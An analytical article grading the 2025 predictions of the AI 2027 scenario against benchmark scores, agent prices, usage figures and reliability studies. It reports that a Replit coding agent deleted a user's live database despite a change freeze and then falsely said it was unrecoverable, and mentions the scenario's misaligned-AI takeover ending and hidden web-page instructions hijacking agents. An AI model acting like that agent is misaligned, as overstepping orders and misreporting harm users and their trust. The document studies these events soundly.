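# How AI 2027's predictions for 2025 turned out

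## What AI 2027 forecast for 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop from 2025 to about 2030. The AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, published it on 3 April 2025. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a browser or a terminal to carry out multi-step tasks, gradually improve. In 2027 OpenBrain automates its own coding, then its own research, and by the end of the year has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and misaligned AIs kill nearly everyone, and another in which OpenBrain slows down for a few months and humans keep control.

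AI 2027's chapters on 2025 are short and much less dramatic than the later ones. Their predictions come with numbers and dates, and those dates have passed, so they can now be checked.

### How the authors built the scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI until 2024. His reputation as a forecaster rests largely on "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it he predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, American export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs. He was wrong about the timing of the chip controls, which he expected in mid-2024 but which came in late 2022, and about a rise in AI propaganda, which did not happen.

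His co-authors included Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, who founded an AI policy advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, who specialized in chips and computing power. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them readable. An outside firm, FutureSearch, supplied independent forecasts of timelines, takeoff and revenue. The AI Futures Project gets most of its funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor.

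Eli Lifland said in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the first draft dated from early 2024, more than a year before publication. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on to an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* explains in its web edition that the forecast for 2025 and 2026 relied heavily on "extrapolating straight lines" for computing power, algorithms and benchmark performance. It describes this part as substantially better grounded than what follows, because the forecast from 2027 on required guessing how far AI would speed up its own development. The tabletop exercise, in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out the arrival of very capable AI, can have contributed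 little to the predictions of benchmark scores for the summer of 2025, since the version offered at publication starts in April 2027 of the scenario.

The AI 2027 team wanted numbers because they found claims about the future "often frustratingly vague", and because concrete predictions let people work out years later who was right. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own results, gives another reason. Forecasters can estimate how fast the world is moving relative to a detailed trajectory, then move the remaining dates earlier or later. The team also offered $100 to anyone who found an error and at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind on an important forecast.

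Each added detail makes the scenario less likely to come true exactly as written, and Lifland says the team knew this. They tried to get the large questions right (timing, misalignment, government involvement) and filled in details that they thought were each improbable. One missed detail is therefore weak evidence against the scenario, much weaker than a lag across many of the numbers would be.

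### Why 2027 was the most likely year and not the median

The authors were not confident in the 2027 date, though the title led many readers and several newspapers to think so. They added a note to the foreword in November 2025 to clarify this. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes the modal year, the single most likely year for a milestone to arrive, from the median, the date by which they give it a 50% chance of having arrived. At publication, 2027 was the mode. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

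A gap between the most likely year and the median is normal when a milestone could come far later than expected but not much earlier. In an invented example, a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over the following decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the total probability reaches only 45% by the end of 2028, so the median falls in the middle of 2029.

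The same invented forecaster reaches a cumulative probability of 20% in mid-2027, which helps make sense of another description of the scenario. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander (2025) told readers to think of it as roughly "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of events moving that fast or faster. He explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept the original dates because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing them would have been annoying.

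This affects what a grade can mean. If AGI comes in mid-2027 in the story, it comes about two and a quarter years after publication. Mid-2028 is three and a quarter years after publication and mid-2031 six and a quarter. Stretching the whole scenario evenly to fit Kokotajlo's median would thus mean progress at about 0.7 times the depicted pace, and fitting Lifland's would mean a little under 0.4 times. The calculation is crude, since a forecaster might expect 2025 to go on schedule and the delays to come later. Still, it shows that a result somewhat below full pace would not contradict what the authors believed in April 2025. (They have since moved their dates several times, in both directions.)

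In a comment on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside reader's assessment, Lifland wrote that the scenario was faster than the team's median forecasts. He still thought it was useful to compare events with the scenario, because it was the team's best guess at what the world would look like on the way to AGI if AGI arrived on the scenario's date.

### The dated claims

The main text of the mid-2025 chapter is mostly descriptive. In it, companies advertise computer-using agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but few people use them. Coding agents begin to work more like employees. The agents look impressive in selected examples but are unreliable in practice. Most of the numbers are in footnotes, and the footnote on revenue, valuation and spending is attached to the early 2026 chapter, where a reader looking for 2025 claims could easily miss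 it.

| Due | Measure | Forecast | Starting point the authors gave | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | OSWorld score | 65% | 38% for OpenAI's Operator | Footnote |
| Mid-2025 | SWE-bench Verified score | 85% | None | Footnote |
| Mid-2025 | Price of the best agents | Hundreds of dollars a month | $200 for ChatGPT Pro, $500 for Devin | Main text, with prices in a note |
| End of 2025 | AI company revenues | Triple over the year | About $4 billion for OpenAI in 2024 | Footnote, with starting point in a supplement |
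| End of 2025 | OpenBrain's valuation | $1 trillion | None | Footnote |
| End of 2025 | Yearly datacenter spending | $400 billion | $270 billion in 2024 | Footnote, with starting point in a supplement |
| End of 2025 | Power draw of OpenBrain's datacenters | 2 gigawatts | None | Footnote |
| End of 2025 | Computation used to train OpenBrain's latest public model | 10^27 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 | Main text |

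OSWorld is a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, such as finding a folder or updating a spreadsheet, done through a graphical desktop. AI 2027 estimated that a skilled non-expert would score about 70%, so it forecast that agents would nearly match such a person within months. Operator, which it used for comparison, was OpenAI's existing computer-using agent. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues from GitHub. For each issue, the model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. Devin, in the price row, is a commercial coding agent.

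FLOP (floating point operations) are the additions and multiplications a computer performs, counted here over an entire training run. AI 2027's forecast of 10^27 FLOP is 50 times its figure for GPT-4. It predicted that OpenBrain's new datacenters would allow 10^28 FLOP once they were running. AI 2027 called this a thousand times GPT-4, but by its own figures the increase is 500 times.

The figure of 10^27 comes from *Compute Forecast*, a supplement by co-author Dean (2025). It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the performance of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2024. Dean assumed that the world had 10 million of these during the training period, that the leading company used 6% of them, and that it devoted 40% of its share to training. That makes 240,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At full capacity from October 2024 to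 May 2025, they would perform about 5 × 10^27 operations. Dean estimated that training uses only 20% to 35% of a chip's capacity, which reduces the total to between 1 × 10^27 and 1.8 × 10^27.

A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The claim of 2 gigawatts also follows from the chip count. AI 2027 forecast that OpenBrain would have 2.5 million H100-equivalents by late 2025. At Dean's figure of 750 watts each, including cooling and other overheads, these would draw about 1.9 gigawatts.

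### What a grader has to decide first

None of these claims can be scored exactly as written. The first problem is that "mid-2025" could mean the middle of the year or the end of a period in the middle of it. In a response posted under *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, an outside reader's check from July 2025, one of the scenario's co-authors explained that he had meant the end of each period, which makes mid-2025 the end of August. He conceded that he had never said so anywhere and that the other reading was natural. August 31 is 150 days after publication, so a target met a month after that date took 20% longer than forecast, whereas one met a month after a July 1 deadline took about a third longer. The end of August seems the fairer choice because the co-author meant it and the date panel beside that chapter shows August 2025, although he clarified this only after the scenario was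 published.

AI 2027 invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company. When the authors graded their own predictions, they compared OpenBrain's revenue and valuation with OpenAI's. That fits the original forecast, since Dean extrapolated the leading company's revenue from OpenAI's figures for 2023 and 2024. He also noted that if a larger firm such as Google or Meta took the lead, his projections would cover only its AI business. A grader could instead use whichever company led on each measure, but this makes the forecast easier to meet, because the scenario has one company ahead on everything at once. The two benchmark targets don't depend on which company is used, because they apply to agents in general.

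AI 2027 gave no starting score for SWE-bench Verified. The best results on the public leaderboard at the time were between 62% and 65%. Anthropic had also reported 70.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by letting the model make several attempts in parallel and using a second scoring system to choose among them. The AI Futures Project started from 72% when it graded the forecast. A higher starting score lowers the forecast's grade whenever the target is missed. For example, if the best score at the deadline had been 79%, agents would have gained 7 of the 13 points needed to get from 72% to the forecast 85%, or 54%, but 14 of the 20 points needed from 65%, or 70%.

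Readers disagree about whether those multiple-attempt scores should count. One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* objected that nobody knew how many attempts such results required or what they cost, and that the scoring system might not work outside the benchmark's own code repositories. The reader who wrote the assessment replied that benchmarks measure capability, not cost. Either position is defensible, but a grader can't reasonably compare a single-attempt score at the start with a multiple-attempt score at the end.

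After the forecast, OSWorld's maintainers fixed bugs and released a successor, OSWorld-Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 28% to about 36%, while Operator's fell from 38% to 31%. The new version is not clearly easier or harder, so a score on it is only an approximate test of a forecast about the original.

The main text, footnotes and supplements are not always consistent. In the footnote, yearly datacenter spending "doubles to $400 billion". Dean's table also has $400 billion for 2025, but it has $270 billion for 2024, an increase of about 48%. Doubling Dean's 2024 figure would give $540 billion. The footnote also has "AI company revenues" tripling, which seems to mean the whole industry, whereas Dean projected that the leading company's revenue would grow three and a half times, from $4 billion to $14 billion. In their grading, the authors instead used $18 billion in annualized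 revenue, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A fast-growing company's annualized revenue at the end of the year will exceed its revenue for the whole year, so the $14 billion and the $18 billion can belong to the same forecast, provided each is compared with a real figure of the same kind. The authors also graded the valuation against a forecast of $500 billion by June 2025.

Lifland told AXRP that the team did most of the compute forecast early and essentially carried its numbers over into the story, while the supplements on timelines and takeoff served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. It therefore makes sense to judge the forecasts for money and computing power by the figures printed in the scenario, such as $400 billion, and to use Dean's supplement to determine what they include. His spending figure covers cooling and energy as well as servers and networking,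 so it shouldn't be compared with a real-world total for chips alone.

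## Checking the description of unreliable, expensive agents

AI 2027's chapter on mid-2025, "Stumbling Agents", is mostly description, which is harder to grade than a predicted benchmark score. Words like "unreliable" and "widespread" have no agreed threshold, so a generous grader can nearly always find some product that fits.

The AI Futures Project graded the passage in three blocks, which it judged correct, "fairly accurate" and "broadly accurate". Outside readers disagreed with one another. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* concluded in mid-July 2025 that agents were behind the scenario's schedule, about 13% of the way from its publication to its self-improving AI of June 2027. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from that autumn, concluded that the scenario got agentic capabilities "essentially right", based on an OSWorld score that came a month late and three points short. Timing probably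 explains part of the disagreement, since OpenAI launched its main consumer agent of the year on 17 July. A benchmark score also reveals little about whether people used the agents or could depend on them, which is most of what the passage is about.

### Personal assistants that few people used

AI 2027 predicted that the advertised personal assistants would check with the user before buying anything. The closest real product was ChatGPT agent, which merged Operator with deep research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. ChatGPT agent worked on its own virtual computer, with a terminal and two kinds of browser, and could read a user's email or calendar if the user connected them.

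OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), suggested asking the agent to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients, or to update a spreadsheet with new financial data. OpenAI had trained the agent to ask permission before making a purchase and to refuse bank transfers. *AI 2027* attributed such requests for permission to users' reluctance to let an agent spend money unsupervised. OpenAI added that confirmation steps limit the damage when hidden instructions on a web page trick an agent into leaking data or taking a harmful action.

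The launch post closely matches the scenario, except that its text never uses the term "personal assistant", which AI 2027 predicted advertisements would emphasize. The AI Futures Project judged this block correct and pointed to an animation at the top of the post in which the agent books a trip on Expedia.

OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT agent scored 45.5% on SpreadsheetBench, a set of 912 editing problems derived from real spreadsheets. Microsoft's Copilot in Excel scored 20.0% and humans 71.3%. Adding up a month's expenses, the scenario's example, is presumably easier than most of these problems. Still, the agent did much better than the existing product and much worse than people, roughly as the scenario described.

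The evidence on usage comes mainly from one person with knowledge of the product, who spoke to the technology news site The Information. ChatGPT agent peaked around its launch at 4 million weekly users, about 11% of the 35 million paying subscribers who used ChatGPT each week. A few months later it had fewer than 1 million, or under 3% if the number of subscribers had stayed the same. OpenAI had wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. That target presumably included free users or had to be sustained over time, since 11% of subscribers would otherwise have met it. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from selling agents, to $1.4 billion.

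At the peak, one in nine paying customers used the agent, a respectable start for a new feature. They made up only 0.6% of the some 680 million people who used ChatGPT in a week, but that comparison is unfair because OpenAI offered the agent only to paying customers. The subsequent fall is better evidence for the scenario's claim about failing to "get widespread usage", because people who had access to the agent had mostly stopped using it. OpenAI's limit of 40 messages a month on the cheaper plans would have held down heavy use, but it can't explain why people stopped using the agent even once a week.

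The Information's source blamed the low usage on confusion about what a general-purpose browsing agent was for. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* also cites problems with speed, reliability and security, and reports that OpenAI turned to specialized agents, such as one for shopping. The scenario gave no reason for the low usage, so these explanations don't count for or against it.

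Interest in agents later grew. The Next Web (2026) reported that by July 2026, OpenAI estimated a combined total of about 10 million weekly users for Codex, which began as a coding agent, and ChatGPT Work, which acts across a person's apps and files. More than a million people were using Codex for work outside software. Many people thus came to use agents for general office work through a coding tool rather than through the shopping and travel tasks advertised in 2025.

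### Unreliable in practice

Several tests from around 2025 bear on how reliable agents were, but they measure different things.

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) tested agents in a simulated software firm with its own code repository, file storage, project tracker and chat system, where a language model played the other employees. The agents were given 175 tasks in software, administration, finance and other departments. Each task has checkpoints worth points, and programs check most of them. The first results came out in December 2024, and newer models were added later. The best agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully completed 30.3% of the tasks. On average, it took 27 steps and cost more than $4 per task.

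With partial credit, the same agent scored 39.3%. Half of that score comes from the share of points earned and half from full completion. If *p* is the average share of points earned, then 0.5*p* + 0.5 × 0.303 = 0.393, so *p* is about 0.48. Since completed tasks earn all their points, the agent must have earned only about a quarter of the points on the tasks it failed, which means most failures were not near misses.

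Some failures were also odd in the way the scenario described. One agent could not find the right person to question on the chat system, so it gave another user that person's name. Another asked a simulated colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, received a name, and ended the task without contacting that person. On many tasks, agents could not get past a welcome message that took one click to close. Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to give the same tasks to people, so it is not clear how far 30% falls below what an ordinary employee would score.

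*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, was a harsher test. It collected 240 freelance projects in design, architecture, video, data analysis and other fields, most of them from workers on the hiring platform Upwork. Each project came with its brief, input files and finished work. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compared each AI result with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The evaluators agreed 94% of the time.

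| Agent or model | Projects completed to a professional standard | Value of those projects |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 |

ChatGPT agent's 1.3% amounts to about three projects. All the projects together were worth $143,991. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the results, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. Some results were counted in more than one category. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes.

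Mazeika and colleagues concluded that agents were far from able to do remote work on their own, but their result only partly tests AI 2027's description of agents as unreliable. An agent that fails nearly every project in a category is incapable of that work rather than unreliable at it. An unreliable agent succeeds often enough that people give it the job, then fails unpredictably. The index also leaves out back-end programming, because evaluators could not easily judge it on their web platform, and includes a lot of visual and audio work, at which the agents of 2025 were weak. Its results confirm that agents were much less useful than their demonstrations suggested, but are weak evidence of how often they failed at the jobs people actually gave them.

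Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment that comes closer to testing reliability. Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator and some baskets, with a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, searched the web for suppliers and answered customers over the messaging service Slack. People did the physical work.

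Claudius did parts of the job well. It quickly found suppliers of unusual products and refused requests for dangerous ones. But it lost money. It passed up $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them too, and Claudius sold the cubes for less than it had paid. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its Anthropic employee discount, it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

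On 1 April 2025, two days before AI 2027 came out, Claudius, an AI agent running a shop for Anthropic's employees, told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic disclosed this in June. The incident closely matches the scenario's line about tasks "bungled in some particularly hilarious way". However, Anthropic's employees were unusual customers, and many were trying to make the agent misbehave. One shop is also not enough evidence to establish a failure rate.

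The best-known failure of the summer involved a coding agent from Replit, a service that writes software from conversational instructions. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was using Replit to build an application and had begun blogging about it on 12 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that within days the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent then falsely told him that the data could not be restored, and he recovered it himself.

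Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company started separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its recovery system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a similar incident a few days later, in which Google's Gemini command-line agent deleted the files of a user who was trying it out. Such stories are poor evidence of how often agents failed, because people rarely post about agents that leave their data intact. But the scenario correctly predicted that these stories would circulate.

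### What the best agents cost

The forecast that the best performance would cost "hundreds of dollars a month" was based on two existing prices, $200 for ChatGPT Pro and $500 for Cognition's Devin. The AI Futures Project did not grade this claim separately but included it in the block it called broadly accurate. The main prices of 2025 only partly matched the forecast.

| Agent | Date | Monthly price |
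|---|---|---|
| Operator | January | $200, at first only in the US |
| OpenAI's deep research | February | $200 at launch, $20 from 25 February |
| Google's Deep Research | February | $20 |
| Devin | Before 3 April | From about $500 |
| Devin 2.0 | From 3 April | From $20, with usage charged at $2.25 a unit |
| ChatGPT agent | July | $200 for 400 messages, $20 for 40 |
| Anthropic's $200 Claude plan | 2025 | $200 |

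People who wanted the most use from the leading agents did pay hundreds of dollars a month. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting as simonw, suspected that Anthropic's $200 plan accounted for a significant part of the company's revenue growth that year, though Anthropic had published no breakdown.

The scenario's "you get what you pay for" also implies that cheaper agents perform worse, but in 2025 a higher price often bought a larger allowance rather than a better agent. A Pro subscriber paid ten times as much as a Plus subscriber and received ten times as many ChatGPT agent messages, so both paid 50 cents a message. The launch post mentions no difference in the agent itself. Similarly, Engadget's *ChatGPT's Deep Research tool can create reports from hundreds of online sources* describes Google's $20 research agent as offering broadly the same capabilities as OpenAI's $200 one, though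 the two may not have been equally good.

Devin's price moved in the opposite direction from the forecast. Cognition's *Devin 2.0* (2025) announced a plan starting at $20 and is dated 3 April 2025, the day AI 2027 came out. The footnote giving Devin's current price as $500 was out of date within hours, at least for the cheapest plan.

The price cut was smaller than it looks for heavy users of Devin. VentureBeat's *Devin 2.0 is here* explains that the $20 was a minimum and that customers paid $2.25 for each "agent compute unit", Cognition's measure of the computing resources Devin uses. The minimum covers about nine units, and a customer using 222 units would again pay about $500. Cognition also kept a $500 team plan until April 2026, according to its *New self-serve plans for Devin* (2026).

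Devin's price cut arguably also fits AI 2027, which says in the same footnote that the most advanced systems keep getting more expensive while the cost of any given level of capability falls by a factor of about 50 a year. But if falling and rising prices both count in its favor, the forecast predicts little. Hundreds of dollars seems to have remained a normal price for heavy use of a leading agent, and AI 2027 appears to have overstated how much a user on a cheap plan would miss.

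### Coding agents as employees

In the scenario, coding agents take instructions over Slack or Microsoft Teams and make substantial changes on their own, "sometimes saving hours or even days". The strongest evidence for this is the growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which became generally available in May 2025. In a funding announcement on 2 September, Anthropic (2025) reported that Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $500 million and that its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. Anthropic's total annualized revenue had just passed $5 billion, so Claude Code supplied about a tenth of it.

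The AI Futures Project quoted these figures and judged the block fairly accurate, though it did not think "an especially large amount" of use had happened in Slack or Teams. That matters because someone who assigns a task over Slack and comes back later for the result is treating the agent as an employee. Developers mostly ran Claude Code in a terminal, where they could watch it work and interrupt it, which is closer to using a powerful tool. The project argued that the spirit of the prediction was right because people used agents with increasing autonomy. That is reasonable, but "like employees" was the most specific part of the claim, and a strict grader would give it only partial credit.

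Revenue also doesn't measure how much time anyone saved. Fortune mentioned that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had coded on its own for nearly seven hours on a complex project. That would satisfy the "hours" in the forecast if the result was usable, but AI 2027 warned readers about single examples of this kind. The one randomized trial of AI coding tools from early 2025 found that they slowed experienced developers down.

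Anthropic reported more than 300,000 business customers and nearly seven times as many large accounts as a year earlier. This only loosely supports the scenario's claim that companies were fitting agents into their work, because the figures cover all of Anthropic's products, including ordinary chat. The scenario also said coding agents were rising "out of public focus", which was wrong by July at the latest. By then the business press had covered Replit's deleted database, and "vibe coding", or writing software by describing it to an AI, had become a familiar phrase.

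### Research agents that search for half an hour

This claim needs little checking. On 2 February, two months before the scenario appeared, OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced an agent that takes 5 to 30 minutes to search the web and write a report. The AI Futures Project included the claim in its "fairly accurate" block without further comment. The sentence may not have been meant as a forecast, since the scenario was describing 2025 as a whole and deep research came out that year.

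From late April, the search improved and more people could use it. OpenAI gave free users five deep research queries a month from 24 April, partly by adding a cheaper version that ran on a smaller model. In July, ChatGPT agent scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, compared with 51.5% for deep research. A forecast about the length of a search could hardly have been wrong, unlike one about search quality or access.

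### How much was already true in April 2025

The same question applies to the rest of the passage. The forecast period was only about five months, and many of the products already existed.

OpenAI had released Operator on 23 January. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) lists the delivery companies DoorDash and Instacart as partners and says the agent should ask for approval before submitting an order. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* reports that in the live demonstration it shopped for groceries, looked for concert tickets and booked a restaurant table. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, noted how much it resembled a demonstration by Anthropic from the previous October. The burrito order in AI 2027 was therefore barely an extrapolation. Devin, too, already accepted tasks over Slack at $500 a month, according to *Devin AI launches*, an early account of the product.

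| Claim | Before 3 April 2025 | By the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that order food and confirm purchases | Operator did both | Still true |
| Agents more advanced than Operator | Not yet | True from July |
| Little use of personal assistants | Operator open only to $200 subscribers | True after wider release |
| Unreliable agents | Low scores on TheAgentCompany | Still true |
| Best agents cost hundreds of dollars | $200 and $500 plans | True for heavy use |
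| Coding agents take tasks over Slack or Teams | Devin did | Not common |
| Coding agents begin to transform programming | Claude Code in its first weeks | Rapid growth |
| Research agents search for half an hour | Deep research did | Still true |

A forecast that August would simply look like April would have been right about the food orders, the confirmations, the unreliability, the half-hour searches and most of the prices. It does about as well as AI 2027 on at least half of the table, so those rows are not evidence of foresight. They show only that AI 2027 described the situation in April correctly and did not predict too much change by August.

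When the AI Futures Project graded a later passage about how companies train their models, it wrote that the description had already been true at publication and that "as predictions go, this was an easy one". Several sentences in the "Stumbling Agents" passage were also already true at publication, but the project did not say this about them.

Three claims had some risk of being wrong. The first was that a better agent than Operator would appear and companies would advertise it. That was likely, because OpenAI had already promised to extend Operator to its cheaper plans, but it might have taken longer.

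The second was that people would not widely adopt these agents. This was still uncertain in April 2025, because Operator's low usage could have been due to its price. The prediction also went against much of what the industry expected. Axios' *OpenAI's new Operator will do web tasks for you* (2025) had reported in January that 2025 was shaping up to be the year of the AI agent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies", a forecast that The Information later called overly optimistic. OpenAI's target for ChatGPT agent shows that the company expected far more use than it got. Someone writing only to hype AI would not have predicted that agents would struggle.

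The third prediction, which seems to be the passage's best, was that specialized coding agents would do much better than general-purpose assistants. Over the same few months, ChatGPT agent lost three quarters of its weekly users while use of Claude Code grew more than tenfold. A forecast that agents would succeed everywhere or fail everywhere would have missed this difference. The prediction was somewhat easier to make because programmers were already the keenest users of AI in early 2025 and the scenario's plot depends on AI becoming good at code. But AI 2027 made it before either product was generally available.

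Most of the passage is of limited use for measuring how fast AI is progressing, even where it is right. A claim that was true in April and still true in December is consistent with progress at the scenario's pace or at half that pace. The claim that agents are unreliable is an especially weak test, because slower progress would leave them less reliable. It could have failed only if agents had improved faster than AI 2027 predicted.

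### Whether coding agents were more reliable than expected

The AI Futures Project called the scenario's sentences on reliability and price broadly accurate, but added that coding agents were possibly "slightly more reliable than we expected". This is an impression, since the project gave no evidence and the original scenario contains no failure rate to compare with. The remark is still notable because it is one of the few places where the project suggests that progress was ahead of the scenario.

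In TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of workplace tasks, agents did better on software engineering than on administration or finance, although administration and finance tasks are arguably easier for people. Xu and colleagues suggested that developers focus on coding because prominent benchmarks measure it, and that most training data for office work is held privately by companies. Such uneven progress would make coding agents more dependable than a general description of "agents" implies.

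The office shop also improved during 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a second report published in December, covers a phase in which Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and had better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. The shop largely stopped having weeks in which it lost money.

Anthropic changed the models and the tools together, so nobody can separate their effects. The company thought one of the most important changes was making Claudius follow a procedure of checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. Claudius was still easy to fool. One employee talked it into a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which American law has banned since 1958, and a colleague had to intervene. Another convinced it that a staff member named Mihir had been elected chief executive. The shop tests general business sense, not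 coding.

Sales of Claude Code are more directly relevant, since programmers are unlikely to keep paying for an agent that wastes their time. On 12 February 2026, Anthropic announced that the product's run-rate revenue was over $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of the year (quoted in Willison 2026). The figure at the end of 2025 was therefore probably not much above $1.2 billion.

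That timing is a reason to be careful with the authors' remark. They were grading a passage about summer 2025, but they wrote the remark in February 2026, when the number of weekly Claude Code users had just doubled in six weeks. The agents of early 2026 could easily have affected how they remembered the agents of July 2025, one of which had just deleted a live database against explicit orders. The remark is more plausible for the end of 2025 than for the middle, which is the period the passage describes.

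Sales can also grow without agents failing less often. Mistakes in code are relatively easy to catch and undo, because programmers can run tests and restore an earlier version of a file. Replit responded to its failure largely by changing what surrounded the agent, so that the same mistake would do less harm. An agent with an unchanged error rate becomes more useful when its errors are easy to catch, and it would seem more reliable to its users.

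This may also explain why the authors found coding agents more reliable than expected even though the agents scored below the forecast on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark counts only the issues a model fixes, so a wrong attempt earns no credit even if a programmer would have noticed it and sent it back.

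## Checking the OSWorld and SWE-bench targets

AI 2027 predicted that by mid-2025 agents would score 65% on OSWorld and 85% on SWE-bench Verified. Agents had reached neither target by the end of August. They passed the OSWorld target about five weeks late and the SWE-bench target more than seven months late. Both delays need some interpretation, because the benchmarks have faults and the same model can score twenty points higher or lower depending on the software around it and the number of steps or attempts it gets.

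| | OSWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 38% (Operator) | 72% |
| Target for mid-2025 | 65% | 85% |
| Best by end of June 2025 | Just over 40% (UI-TARS, Claude 4) | About 73% (Claude Sonnet 4, 22 May) |
| Best by end of August 2025 | 60.8% (CoACT-1, 4 August) | 74.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) or 74.9% (GPT-5), both early August |
| Best by end of December 2025 | 72.6% (Agent S3, 11 December) | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November) |

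The SWE-bench scores in the table are for single attempts. The OSWorld scores for August and December come from the revised version, OSWorld-Verified.

### What an OSWorld task asks for

An OSWorld task consists of an instruction and a virtual computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, often with a file already open. In one task, the agent has to make a copy of the last two slides of a presentation. In another, it has to make the background of an image green without changing the object in front. The agent controls the mouse and keyboard by writing short Python commands. When it stops, a script checks whether the computer is in the right final state, and the steps in between don't affect the score.

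Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the median OSWorld task takes six actions, such as clicks or text entries, and that people needed a median of two minutes. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent has to point this out. *OSWorld*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model at the time completed 12.24%. AI 2027's figure of 70% for a skilled non-expert presumably comes from this human test. The people tested were college students, some of whom were probably new to programs like the image editor GIMP.

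### How late agents were on OSWorld

Agents had to gain 27 points from Operator's 38% to reach the target, and they had made little progress by June. AIgazine's *The Race to Human-Level Computer Use* reports that ByteDance's UI-TARS and Anthropic's Claude 4 crossed 40% by the middle of the year. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the OSWorld team's table of verified results, lists CoACT-1, from Salesforce and two American universities, at 60.8% on 4 August. That is 22.8 points above Operator, or 84% of the gain AI 2027 forecast.

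A grader can instead measure the delay. Simular's Agent S3 was the first to pass 65%, scoring 69.9% on 4 October. That was 184 days after AI 2027 came out, and the forecast allowed 150, so agents moved at 150/184, or 0.82 times the forecast pace. The two measures agree well. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* guessed in July that agents might reach the two benchmark targets six months after AI 2027's release, which was right almost to the day for OSWorld.

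However, Agent S3 made ten attempts at each task and picked one. With a single attempt, it scored 62.6%, below the target. The first verified single-attempt score above 65% came on 11 December, when Agent S3 running on Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 66.0% over five runs. Counting from that date gives a pace of 150/252, or 0.60.

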